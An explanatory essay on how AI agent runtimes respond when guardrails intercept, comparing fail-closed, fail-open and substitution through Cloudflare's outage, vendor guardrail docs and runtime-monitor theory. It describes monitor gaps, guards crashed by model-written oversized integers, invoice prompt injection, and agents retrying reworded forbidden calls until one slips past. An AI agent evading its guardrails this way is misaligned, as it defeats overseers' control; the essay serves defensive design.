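# Fail closed, fail open or substitute: what an agent runtime should do when a guardrail intercepts

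## What happens when a guardrail intercepts an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next and acts through tools, which are functions or services that search files, query databases, send messages or move money. The model can choose badly, and outsiders can plant instructions in the text it reads, so developers add guardrails. A guardrail is software outside the model that checks an input, a tool call, a tool's result or an answer and can intervene. An interception occurs when the guardrail prevents content or an action from proceeding unchanged. The runtime, which is the program that runs the agent, must then respond. It can fail closed, so that the action happens only if the guardrail has approved it, fail open, so that the action goes ahead without approval, or substitute something else for what the guardrail held back.

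Any checking component in the path of live traffic raises the same problem, and Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is a well-documented example. Cloudflare's network carries requests between websites and their visitors. Bot Management, a module on that path, uses a machine-learning model to score every request for signs of automation, and website owners can write rules that block traffic based on the score. The model needs a configuration file, which Cloudflare was regenerating every five minutes. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, the individual traits it weighs, but the duplicates pushed the new file past the module's limit of 200.

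Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and the two handled the oversized file differently. The new proxy crashed and returned HTTP 5xx (server error) codes, so visitors saw an error page. The old proxy returned no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers' blocking rules acted on the zero as they would on any other score and turned away large numbers of genuine visitors, while customers whose rules ignored the score saw no effect.

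An error page is easier to recognize as a failure than a zero, which looks like a real score. But the error pages didn't show what had caused the failure. Good and bad files alternated for a while, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team first suspected an attack. Returning a zero still did less harm in some places. At 13:05 the engineers moved two dependent services back to the old proxy, where Cloudflare wrote that the impact was smaller. During the same outage, the company's email security product lost a source of reputation data and kept processing mail with less accurate spam detection, which is close to failing open. Its login service for company applications showed an error page to everyone whose authentication failed, and none of them reached the application.

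A month later, Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* (2025) that it "should not have dropped traffic by default" when the bot module failed, and that it could have let requests pass with "a passable classification". That would again have been an invented score, but one that erred towards admitting visitors. According to a second *Code Orange* post, of 1 May 2026, software on the network now uses the last known good configuration where possible ("fail stale"). Otherwise, Cloudflare has chosen case by case whether to fail open or closed, according to whether reduced service is better than none. Bot Management fails open as a last resort. This is a judgement about web traffic, where a missed bot usually does less harm than a website that is down, and it does not automatically apply to an agent that can move money.

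### The agent loop and the places for a check

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. The runtime connects them in a loop. It sends the model the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, which contains the tool's name and arguments. The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without another tool call. The model has no direct access to outside systems such as a database or a bank, so it has no independent way to check that the text the runtime supplies as a tool's result is what the tool returned.

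Suppose a company gives such an agent its supplier invoices. The agent reads an invoice, looks up the supplier's bank details with one tool, sends the payment with another, and reports to the finance team. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio*, the manual of a commercial agent builder, lists four places where a guardrail can check a run like this:

- The input, before it reaches the model. Here a guardrail might find an instruction hidden in the text of the invoice.
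- The tool call, after the model has asked for a tool and before the tool runs. The guardrail might object to the amount of a payment.
- The tool result, after the tool has returned data and before the model processes it, such as the record that comes back from the bank-details lookup.
- The output, before the runtime delivers it. The report to the finance team might contain an account number that its readers should not see.

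A guardrail can stop a tool from acting by checking the tool call, but by the time it checks the result, the tool has already acted. This hardly matters for a lookup, because reading a record changes nothing, but it matters a great deal for the payment tool. If the guardrail withholds the confirmation of a transfer, the money has still gone, and the agent isn't told that the transfer went through.

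Even an input check can come too late to stop a tool from running. In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's kit for building agents, input guardrails run alongside the model by default to save time, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a guardrail is triggered. Developers can make the model wait for the check, but this slows the response. The SDK also runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the last, and its tool guardrails do not apply to the built-in tools that operate a computer or a command line. AWS similarly notes that in systems of several agents, guardrails at each model's boundary do not inspect the data that passes between agents through their tools.

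### Guard verdict and guard fault

Sometimes a guardrail holds up an action because it judged the action a violation (a guard verdict). At other times it has crashed, timed out or returned nothing, so there is no judgement to act on (a guard fault). Cloudflare's outage was a guard fault, because the bot model had not flagged anyone.

The right response may depend on whether the guardrail returned a verdict against the action or failed to return one. Letting an action through after a verdict overrules a judgement that the action is bad, whereas letting one through after a fault only means proceeding without a judgement. A broken guardrail blocks every action it is supposed to check, so most of what it stops may be ordinary work. A retry can also fix a timeout, but it should not change a verdict.

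Some products have a separate setting for guard faults. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, a layer Shaw built to check agents' tool calls. Oathpost normally returns ALLOW or DENY. If it reaches no decision, its closed fail mode refuses the call, while its open mode, the default, lets the call proceed and raises an alert. Oathpost also evaluates every request with two separate policy engines and returns no decision if their results differ, so a guard fault can occur without a crash. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, a commercial add-on to OpenAI's kit, also has an option for when the guard cannot evaluate a call. If the developer sets it to "deny", the agent receives the same type of denial message as after a real DENY.

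The model writes the arguments of a tool call, so it can cause some faults in the guard that inspects the call. Shaw replayed 1,360 generated test cases through Oathpost and found that a tool call with an integer of 2^53 or more never reached the policy when it came through the hook for coding agents. In closed sessions, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. In open sessions, it did not stop the call, and only a counter changed.

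Ordinary code can also blur the difference. The sample code in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has a second model check whether a user wants help with maths homework. In the TypeScript version, the guardrail trips only if that model's output contains the value "true". If the output is missing, the comparison is false and the request goes ahead, so the sample fails open. The Python version reads the same field directly and would raise an error in that case. A detail of syntax therefore determines how each version fails. The guide's wording can confuse readers too, because it uses "when a guardrail fails" to refer to a guardrail that has worked and found a violation.

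### The responses that runtimes offer

Tool guardrails in OpenAI's kit return one of three behaviours. With `allow`, the run continues. With `rejectContent`, the runtime returns a message in place of the tool's result, and skips the tool if the check came before the call. With `throwException`, the runtime raises an error and the run halts. Developers can also have the runtime pause for approval before a sensitive call. The runtime saves the state of the run without executing the tool, and resumes from that state once a person or a policy has approved or rejected the call. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if the reviewer times out or becomes unavailable.

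Arcjet tells developers not to raise an error from inside its guardrail, because the error will either halt the whole run or be silently caught by the kit's default error handler.

Other products edit the content and let the rest through. Cloudera's guardrails either block a request with an error message or replace the sensitive part with a placeholder. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, has four strategies for personal data. It can raise an exception, insert a label such as [REDACTED_TYPE], where TYPE is the type of data, hide all but the last digits of a number, or replace the value with a hash, a code that is always the same for the same value, so analysts can still match records. By default, LangChain's *PIIMiddleware* doesn't apply these strategies to tool results. Both companies call some of this "masking". Fault-tolerance engineers use that word to mean nearly the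 opposite, handling a fault so that the user sees normal service.

A refusal notice is a substitute, like the placeholder, because the model receives text that the tool did not produce. When `rejectContent` replaces the tool's output with "Output contained sensitive data.", the substitute is marked, meaning that its wording shows it is a replacement. An unmarked substitute, like Cloudflare's zero, is one that the reader could mistake for a genuine result. The developer writes the message, so the same mechanism could just as easily produce an unmarked substitute such as "No records found."

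### Fault, error, failure and safe state

Engineering has standard terms for what went wrong at Cloudflare. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as an event in which the service delivered departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it can lie dormant for years before something activates it.

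In Cloudflare's case, one dormant fault was a database query that did not specify a database. The change of permissions activated it. The duplicate rows in the configuration file were the error, and the failure came when the bot module stopped producing correct scores. The failure of one component is a fault for the next component that depends on it, so a failed guardrail counts as a fault for the runtime.

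Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish signalled failures, which the system reports to its users, from unsignalled ones. The new proxy's error pages were signalled failures, while the old proxy's zeros were unsignalled, so the customers' rules could not detect the problem. Detectors can also report a loss of service that has not occurred, which the same taxonomy calls a false alarm. A guardrail raises a false alarm when it intercepts something acceptable.

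A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. NASA requires safety-critical software to start and end in a known safe state. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies "fail-safe" to anything that can enter or remain in a safe state when a failure occurs. It doesn't specify which state is safe, and a note in Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015) says that the safe conditions should be defined "for the particular application". The IADC Lexicon's *Safe State* entry, from a drilling industry glossary, reproduces an ISO definition with two warnings: some states stay safe only while something continuously controls the process, and a state that is safe for one hazard may make another more likely.

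Both warnings apply to the invoice agent, so halting it does not by itself leave the business in a safe state. If it stops before paying, the company is protected from fraud but may incur a late fee if nobody notices in time. If it stops after sending a payment but before recording it in the ledger, the next run may treat the invoice as unpaid and pay it again.

The words "open" and "closed" also have different meanings in other trades. An open electrical circuit carries no current, so a circuit that fails open lets nothing through, which is the opposite of what the phrase means for a guardrail. According to Alarm.com's article *What is the difference between fail-safe and fail-secure*, a magnetic lock needs a closed circuit and constant power to stay locked, so opening the circuit unlocks the door. For a valve, "fail open" means that a spring moves it to the open position when power is lost.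 Whether that position is safe depends on what the pipe carries. An engineer might want a cooling-water valve to fail open and a fuel valve to fail closed.

### The invoice agent after an interception

In the supplier-payment example, the agent has read an invoice and called the lookup tool. The tool has found the supplier's bank details, but a guardrail intercepts the result before any payment goes out. The table shows what the agent would receive under each response and what could happen next.

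| Response | What the agent receives | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Nothing; the run ends with an error | The invoice stays unpaid until a person or another program picks it up |
| Let the result through | The original record | The agent pays the account in the record, whoever owns it |
| Redact | "[REDACTED]" where the account number was | The agent can tell that a number exists, but not why it is missing, and may look for it elsewhere |
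| Return an empty result | An empty list | The agent takes it that the supplier has no bank details on file |
| Return an older result | Last month's details | The agent pays last month's account and reports success |
| Refuse explicitly | A notice that a check withheld the result | The agent can report the interception and leave the invoice for a person |

The empty list and last month's details are unmarked substitutes. An empty list is especially hard to recognise as a substitute, because the lookup tool also returns one when a supplier has no details on file. An agent that accepts the empty list as accurate might reasonably write to the address on the invoice to ask for an account number, and if the invoice is forged, that request goes to the forger. "[REDACTED]" is harder to mistake for data, but the agent still has to guess why the data was withheld. Researchers have tested how agents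 reason from withheld and replaced results.

The best row of the table depends on why the guardrail intercepted. If a fraudster has altered the supplier's record to name a different account, the original is the worst thing the runtime could return, and last month's details happen to be correct. If the supplier really did change banks and a filter for personal data mistook the new account number for a credit card number, the original is correct, and last month's details send the money to an account that the supplier may have closed. If the guardrail timed out, the record may be perfectly good, and a second attempt would probably show whether it is.

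Cloudflare's preference for the last known good file suits a bot model, where the company says the worst loss would have been some real-time fine-tuning. Bank details are different because they can stay correct for years and then become wrong in a single day, and a guardrail against payment fraud should detect changes to them.

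## What stopping, suppressing and replacing can guarantee

In security research, a monitor is a program that sits between a target program and the system that carries out the target's actions. In an agent, the target is the model, and the monitor is the runtime together with its guardrails. Since 2000, researchers have proved what a monitor can guarantee if it can only halt the target, and what more it can guarantee if it can also drop, add or replace actions. None of the proofs concern language models, and some of their assumptions don't hold for agents.

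### Halting and safety properties

A trace is the sequence of steps in one run of a program. If the invoice agent looks up the supplier's bank details, pays, records the payment in the ledger and reports to the finance team, its trace is `lookup; pay; record; report`. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that check each step just before it happens and terminate the program if the step would break the policy. Firewalls and most access checks in operating systems work this way.

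Such a monitor can enforce only some policies because it has little information. It observes a single run, so the policy must classify each trace without reference to any other. It can't see later steps, and the target may stop at any time, so the monitor can't let an unacceptable partial trace continue in case a later step repairs it. Every continuation of an unacceptable trace must therefore be unacceptable too. The monitor also has to intervene at some definite point, so an unacceptable trace must already be unacceptable after finitely many steps.

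Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. Formally, a set of traces G is a safety property if every trace σ outside G has a step i such that σ[..i]τ is outside G for every continuation τ, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Schneider's simplest example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second state it halts the target at any attempt to send.

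The ledger shows why halting can't enforce more than this. Suppose the agent must record every payment. The trace `lookup; pay` breaks this policy if the run ends there, but `lookup; pay; record` satisfies it. A monitor that halts the agent at `pay` prevents a legitimate run, and one that lets `pay` through can't make the agent record the payment. The policy is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. In Schneider's similar example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything else before delivering it, but can't stop the provider from doing nothing.

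"Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, because once the time has passed the delay cannot be undone. But Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce it, since halting the target does not stop the clock. The same problem applies to other deadlines, such as an invoice's due date.

Blocking too much never breaks a safety property. Schneider mentions the limiting case of an overly strict policy, a monitor that permits no actions and so satisfies every safety property. This is the formal argument for failing closed after a guard fault, because a blocked action can't violate a safety property, whatever the missing verdict would have been. The argument is weak if the agent also has work to finish, because safety properties don't measure the work lost to false alarms. Monitors in series enforce all their policies at once, so each added guardrail adds both its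 guarantee and its false alarms.

Schneider also considered telling the target that a step would violate the policy and letting it choose another. Adding this option to termination does not change which policies a monitor can enforce. A monitor that can only notify the target, and never terminate it, can enforce fewer policies, because some leave no acceptable next step. For example, when an agent has reached a limit on the length of its run, a refusal notice cannot enforce the limit, because any further step would exceed it. Schneider was unsure how much such policies matter in practice.

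### Dropping and adding actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treated the monitor as an editor of the target's actions. They described four kinds of automaton, or abstract machine, that differ in the edits they may make. They set two conditions for a good one: soundness, which requires all observable output to obey the policy, and transparency, which requires the monitor to preserve the meaning of any target trace that already obeys the policy.

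Suppose a policy requires every payment to have a ledger entry directly before or after it. The agent might forget the entry, or it might make one straight after paying. When `pay` arrives, the monitor cannot tell which of these two runs it is in. The table gives one reasonable output of each automaton for each run.

| Automaton | Permitted edits | Agent forgets: `lookup; pay; report` | Agent records: `lookup; pay; record; report` |
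|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Halt | `lookup` | `lookup` |
| Suppression | Halt, drop actions | `lookup; report` | `lookup; record; report` |
| Insertion | Halt, add actions | `lookup; record; pay; report` | `lookup; record; pay; record; report` |
| Edit | Halt, drop and add actions | `lookup; report` | `lookup; pay; record; report` |

All eight outputs are sound, but truncation and suppression are not transparent, because they block a payment that the agent would have recorded properly. Suppression also leaves a ledger entry for a payment that never happened, which this policy does not forbid. Insertion is transparent only if the order of the two actions doesn't matter and the ledger ignores duplicate entries. The edit automaton holds back `pay` until it receives the next action. If that action is `record`, it releases both; otherwise, it drops the payment.

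Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite traces that a computer can decide. The automaton withholds all actions until the trace so far is valid, then releases them. The proof requires a target that keeps producing actions while its earlier ones wait, which limits how far the result supports runtimes that edit.

They also analysed a stricter standard, precise enforcement, under which the monitor must pass on each action of a valid run before processing the next. If the target may attempt any sequence of actions, all four automata can enforce only safety properties under this standard, because a monitor that has altered an invalid beginning can no longer pass on a valid continuation step by step. Ligatti and colleagues recommend precise enforcement for interactive programs, where an action usually has to return a value before the program can continue.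 An agent that reads the result of each tool call before writing the next is such a program. In the ledger example, the edit automaton waits for `record` before releasing `pay`, but the agent may be waiting for confirmation of the payment before it asks for `record`.

Developers can recover some of the lost power by restricting what the target can do. Ligatti and colleagues describe a preprocessing step that inserts code into a program to close every open file on exit. A truncation automaton can let such a program open a file, because the inserted code is certain to close it later. The invoice agent could similarly have a single tool that both pays and records. The guardrail would then have one action to approve or refuse, and the code inside the tool would have to ensure that no payment goes unrecorded. Some models can also request several tools in one turn, which lets the runtime inspect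 `pay` and `record` together before it runs either.

### Something has to come back

Reddy (2009) observed in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* that, in many real systems, a program cannot continue until its action has returned a result. Earlier models did not include results. Ligatti and Reddy pointed out in 2010 that the edit-automaton model cannot represent even a program that reads an input and prints it back, because what the program prints depends on what it received.

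Mandatory results automata are monitors that can edit results as well as actions. Each time the monitor receives an event, which is either an action from the target or a result from the system, it moves to a new state and emits one event, which is either an action for the system to execute or a result for the target. The transition function is δ: Q × E → Q × E, where Q is the set of states and E the set of events. The monitor can carry out several actions of its own before it returns a result to the target, but it must return one before it receives the target's next action.

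One of their examples is a monitor that hides files. The target requests a directory listing, the monitor passes the request on, and the system returns `foo.txt` and `.hidden`. The monitor removes `.hidden` and returns only `foo.txt`. In another example, the target requests a shutdown of the computer. The monitor shows the user a confirmation box and executes the shutdown only if the user accepts. If the user cancels, the target receives a null result. This monitor closely resembles a runtime that pauses for human approval.

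Mandatory results automata can do more than truncation automata. They can do less than edit automata because they cannot wait for the target's later actions before deciding on an earlier one. Reddy showed that these monitors can enforce every safety policy and some liveness policies.

Under this model, an agent runtime can't silently drop a tool call and let the agent carry on, as the edit automata seemed to allow, because the agent is waiting for a result. The runtime must either end the run or return something to the agent, even if it is only an empty string. When OpenAI's kit replaces a blocked call with a message, it returns a result without running the tool, which this model permits and the edit automata could not express.

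The filtered directory listing is a substitute that is deliberately unmarked, because a notice that the monitor had removed a file would reveal that the file exists. But a target that relied on the listing might delete a directory that only appears empty. Ligatti and Reddy's policies can refer to both what the monitor received and what it returned, so a policy could require the filtering, as theirs does, or require a notice on every altered result. Either policy is enforceable, but the theory doesn't cover how to choose between them.

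### Choosing among valid outputs

Soundness constrains the output when the target misbehaves and transparency constrains it when the target behaves well, but neither specifies which valid output should replace an invalid one. In the ledger example, when the agent forgets its entry, the monitor could stop the agent (`lookup`), cancel the payment (`lookup; report`) or add the missing entry (`lookup; record; pay; report`), and all three count as correct.

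Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found this gap when they tried, as an exercise, to prove that an example in the edit-automata work followed from its theorem. In the example, a market customer who takes a number of apples must pay for the same number, and the automaton issues a warning if someone takes apples and then does something else before paying. The proof of the theorem constructs a different automaton, which releases only the longest valid beginning of a trace.

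Both automata gave acceptable output for valid traces. Bielova and Massacci then tried a customer who takes one apple, browses, then pays for two apples and takes two. Based on the English description of the policy, they thought the monitor should replace the first `take` with a warning and let the rest through. The automaton from the example issued the warning and released the later purchase, but dropped the browsing. The automaton from the proof released nothing, although the later purchase was valid. Both satisfy the formal definition of enforcement, and Bielova and Massacci concluded that the only repair available in the theory was "amputation".

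In a later paper, Bielova and Massacci gave the example of a hospital that dispenses drugs under a security automaton. If one doctor left out a required entry, the automaton would then stop every doctor's requests for every drug. Companies that run one agent for many users could have the same problem if a violation in one user's task halts the whole process.

*Predictability of Enforcement* (2011) proposes a condition on how the monitor fixes bad traces, so that the system still behaves reasonably. Researchers wanted a limit of this kind because, without one, a monitor can enforce almost any property, but not necessarily in a useful way (Taleb et al., 2023). Ligatti and colleagues had noticed the extreme case: a monitor that ignores the target and always emits the same harmless actions is sound for any property that permits those actions.

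The runtime has the same freedom when it intercepts the bank-details lookup. If the policy states only that the flagged account number must not reach the agent, an empty list, last month's details and a refusal notice are all sound substitutes. An invented account number is also sound if it differs from the flagged one. A developer who wants to exclude misleading substitutes has to say so in the policy, because a proof of soundness does not rule them out.

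### Detectors, correctors and masking

Fault-tolerance theory studies what a program must contain to keep working when something goes wrong. It distinguishes detectors, which check whether a condition holds, from correctors, which restore a condition after a fault has broken it. A guardrail is a detector. Theorists have proved that a program that satisfies a safety property contains detectors, and that a program that eventually returns to both safe and useful behaviour contains correctors. They also distinguish three grades of fault tolerance, which correspond roughly to a runtime's three responses.

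| Tolerance | Safety during the fault | Progress | Components | Nearest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Kept | May stop | Detectors | Fail closed |
| Nonmasking | May lapse | Resumes eventually | Correctors | Let the action through and repair the damage |
| Masking | Kept | Kept | Detectors and correctors | Substitute a correct value |

Failing closed is the closest match to a fail-safe program. Such programs suit nuclear plants and train control, where avoiding an accident matters more than uninterrupted service, and engineers may have a backup system take over after the halt. An agent runtime that fails closed without a human or automatic backup stays safe but leaves the work undone. A refusal notice is also fail-safe, although it lets the agent continue with other parts of its task.

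Failing open counts as "nonmasking" only if a corrector later finds the damage and repairs it. An alert alone isn't a corrector because it doesn't repair anything. If the agent changes a draft document without approval, a person can restore the earlier version, but if it pays a fraudster, the company may never recover the money, so the runtime may have no corrector for that action. On this theory, fail-open settings are therefore easier to defend for reversible tools than for tools in general.

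Substitution fits its fault-tolerance counterpart, masking, least closely. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Tolerating Active Faults* describes masking as correcting wrong values so that the module meets its specification as if no error had occurred. A memory chip can mask a flipped bit because the extra bits stored with the data determine the original value. A runtime that substitutes last month's bank details for a supplier masks the error only if the supplier has not changed banks since. Without a second source for the correct value, a runtime can produce output that looks normal but cannot guarantee that it is correct.

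Guard faults complicate the scheme further because the detector itself has failed. A fault-tolerant program needs detectors that also tolerate faults, and a fail-safe program needs at least a detector that never reports a condition as true when it is false. A guardrail that has timed out meets the fail-safe requirement unless the runtime treats its silence as approval, as it does under a fail-open setting. A second guardrail of a different design could supply the missing judgement, but it would help little if both depended on the same overloaded service. According to the LibreTexts chapter, an algorithm can cope only with faults that its designers anticipated and that it detects.

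### From a signalled failure to a wrong value

Runtimes often hide problems they have already detected. When a guardrail intercepts the bank-details lookup, returning a refusal notice makes the result what Avižienis and colleagues call a signalled failure.

If the runtime returns an empty list instead, the agent receives a well-formed but false answer. The taxonomy classes a wrong value as a content failure, and here nothing signals it. The runtime had the information needed for a warning but discarded it, so the interception goes undetected in later steps.

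If the agent then tells the finance team that the supplier has no details on file, its report is a second unsignalled failure, and this one reaches people. By then, the only record of the guardrail's involvement is in the runtime's logs, if it wrote any.

Engineers have built systems on both sides of this choice. Fail-stop processors halt in a way that other processors can detect, while failure-oblivious computing makes up values for invalid memory reads so that a program can keep running. The taxonomy does not rule out the second approach, and a correct substitute avoids the failure. But it also shows the risk that the substitute is wrong and unmarked, so the agent has no reason to doubt it.

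### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

Most of the proofs assume that a computer can decide whether a trace obeys the policy, which Bielova and Massacci describe as relying on an oracle. A rule such as "no payment above 10,000 euros" needs no oracle, but a rule against leaking confidential information does, and developers often use a classifier or a second language model in place of the oracle. Such a guardrail estimates whether the policy holds, and it may return different verdicts on the same text. A missed violation breaks soundness and a false alarm breaks transparency, even if the runtime carries out every verdict perfectly.

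Repeated attempts make the difference between halting and continuing larger than in the theory, where a perfect monitor loses nothing by letting the target try again. If a guardrail misses 5% of violations and its mistakes are independent, an agent that responds to refusals by trying ten wordings of the same forbidden call has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one through. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be lower, or higher if the agent learns from each refusal what to change. A runtime that halts at the first interception avoids the added risk from retries.

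The monitor must also observe every relevant action. Schneider's ban on sending after reading works only if whoever writes the policy has identified every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent with access to a command line can send messages in many ways, and the tool guardrails in OpenAI's kit do not cover its built-in command-line tool. A monitor may also be unable to prevent an action it observes, so Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's analysis by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A guardrail that checks a tool's result can only observe the tool's action, because the action has already happened.

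Schneider also requires that the target be unable to interfere with the monitor. Conventional software achieves this by keeping the monitor's memory out of the target's reach. An agent's guardrail has to read text written by the model or an attacker, so separate memory does not fully isolate it. The oversized integers that kept Shaw's test cases from reaching the policy are a small example. A guardrail that is a language model is more exposed, because the text it inspects may contain instructions addressed to it.

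Some policies that developers want for agents aren't properties of single traces. Schneider notes that a monitor cannot exactly enforce a ban on information flow, because whether a secret influenced an output depends on what the program would have done with a different secret. The same problem arises when an invoice contains hidden instructions. The trace shows that the agent read the invoice and then paid an account, but not whether it would have paid that account without the instructions. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired policy, such as forbidding any payment to a new account after the agent has read outside text. This rule is a safety property, so halting is enough to enforce it, but it also blocks legitimate payments to a supplier that has changed banks.

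## The case for stopping

Most people who recommend failing closed argue from experience rather than from the proofs about which policies a monitor can enforce by halting its target. Designers make mistakes, and people usually notice a mistake that blocks something sooner than one that lets something through.

### Refusal as the default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for software that controls access to stored information. One of them, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it.

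Saltzer and Schroeder argue from what happens when a designer makes a mistake. If a mechanism admits only the users on a list and the designer leaves someone off, that person can't work and complains, so the designer soon corrects the list. If the mechanism admits everyone except the users on a list, an omission lets someone in, and normal use may never reveal it. They add that in a large system the designers will have given some objects too little thought, and the default determines what happens to those.

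The invoice agent has the same problem with tools. A developer might add a tool that edits suppliers' bank details and forget to write a rule for it. A permission-based runtime would refuse the agent's first attempt to use the tool, while an exclusion-based runtime would let the agent edit the details.

The principle of fail-safe defaults requires more than failing closed when a guardrail faults. A guardrail that checks for signs of fraud and passes everything else still allows payments by default, even if the runtime blocks every call when the guardrail times out. The timeouts will cause visible refusals, but fraud that the guardrail doesn't recognise will go through unnoticed. To follow the principle fully, the guardrail would have to pass a payment only on positive grounds, such as a matching purchase order and an account number that the company has already verified.

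*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a commercial layer that applies the fail-closed principle to agents. The layer issues a signed permit specific to each action it authorises, and the tool should execute nothing without a valid permit. If the layer crashes, it issues no permit, so failing closed does not depend on the runtime's error-handling code. In Fatmi's tests, the layer denied or deferred all 200 requests that hit a timeout or a kill switch (a control that halts agents immediately).

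The same tests suggest that the tools need as much attention as the layer. Fatmi found that 99.93% of execution attempts in normal operation did not result in an action running without a permit, which means that about 7 in 10,000 did. Fatmi attributes these failures to faults that the test program injected and to deliberately malformed requests, but a fail-closed design has to hold under those conditions.

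Saltzer and Schroeder could count on users to complain when a system refused them access. But an agent that is refused overnight may try another tool or leave an invoice out of its report, so the runtime has to alert someone itself.

They also offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and counted denial of use as a security violation, alongside unauthorised reading and changes. If a supplier can crash the guardrail by sending a malformed invoice, a runtime that fails closed protects the company's money but lets that supplier hold up everyone else's payments.

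### Fail-stop processors

Fault-tolerance researchers reached a similar position by thinking about broken machines. A faulty processor can produce any output at all, and other machines may act on it. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed building systems from processors that halt automatically in response to any internal failure, before its effects become visible. A year later, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, listed three properties that such a processor needs:

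- **Halt on failure.** It halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
- **Failure status.** Any other processor can detect that it has failed and halted.
- **Stable storage.** Part of its storage survives any failure, and every other processor can read it.

Halting alone is not enough for a system that must deliver results on time. Another processor has to take over, and it needs to know that the first has stopped and how far it got. A runtime that only raises an error and ends the run signals, at most, that the invoice agent has stopped. If the agent's progress existed only in the memory of the process that ended, whoever takes over can't tell from the runtime whether the agent had already paid the invoice.

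Some systems infer from a timeout that a processor has halted. Schneider warns that processors with unsynchronised clocks might then disagree about whether another has halted, which could be disastrous if it is still running. A scheduler that stops waiting for a slow invoice agent and starts a second one creates a similar risk, because both agents may pay the same invoice.

Real processors do not have the three properties, but Schneider showed how to approximate them. To tolerate k failures, k + 1 processors run the same program and 2k + 1 processors each keep a copy of the stable storage. Whenever the program writes a result, the storage processors compare the k + 1 versions and, if they differ, signal the processors running the program to halt. If more than k failures occur, the group may do anything, and no finite amount of hardware can rule that out.

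The comparison works only if the copies fail independently, which Schneider infers from their running on different processors. That inference is reasonable for hardware faults, but copies of one program share its bugs. The method suits language models even less. Two copies of a model may write different calls that are both acceptable, so a disagreement does not prove a fault. A forged invoice may also lead both copies to write the same wrong call.

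### The NIST controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use. Three of its entries are relevant to stopping, and they differ in how much they leave the organisation to decide.

The strictest requirement is "fail secure", which covers devices at a system's boundary, such as firewalls and application gateways. When one of them fails, the system must keep its intended security properties. The failure must not let outside information into the device or release information without permission. A guardrail that checks traffic between an agent and outside services does a similar job, so by analogy the runtime should block that traffic when the guardrail fails.

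"Fail in known state" is more flexible. The control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-24 Fail In Known State*, leaves blanks for the types of failure, the state the system should fail to, and the information it should preserve, so the known state need not be a complete halt. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* adds that preserved information helps the organisation restart with less disruption, which is also the purpose of Schneider's stable storage.

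The third control requires the organisation to alert named people within a set time when logging fails, and then to take any further action it has chosen. That action can range from overwriting the oldest records to shutting the system down, but the organisation may also choose to do nothing more. A stricter enhancement requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless another logging system is available. NIST acknowledges that some logging failures are not severe enough to justify fully shutting down a system that supports core business functions.

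NIST's minor update to the catalogue in August 2025 listed no changes to these controls. Together, the controls support failing closed at the boundary and a graded response elsewhere. The logging control also raises the question of whether an agent should act when its guardrail works but the runtime cannot record the decision. A fail mode for guard faults does not cover this case.

### One call, one run or every agent

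"Stop" can mean that the runtime refuses one tool call, ends one agent's run, or halts every agent a company operates. Each suits different causes and leaves different work to do afterward.

| What stops | When it makes sense | What it leaves in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The guardrail objects to a particular payment | One invoice stays unpaid, and the agent continues with the others |
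| One run | The agent may have read planted instructions | The rest of the batch waits, and a payment may lack its ledger entry |
| Every agent | All agents share a stolen password or a faulty tool | Each run stops at a different step, and unrelated work stops too |

Refusing one call does the least damage to other work, but if a forged invoice misled the agent, that invoice is still in its conversation and the agent may try again. Ending the run removes that risk but also discards whatever the agent had worked out about the legitimate invoices in the same batch, unless the runtime has saved it.

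Halting every agent is reasonable when a problem has a common cause, but a company can also do it by accident. If all its agents depend on one guardrail service and every runtime fails closed, an outage of that service stops each agent at its next checked call. A rule meant for single calls then halts the whole fleet, and staff have to check many runs at once for half-finished payments.

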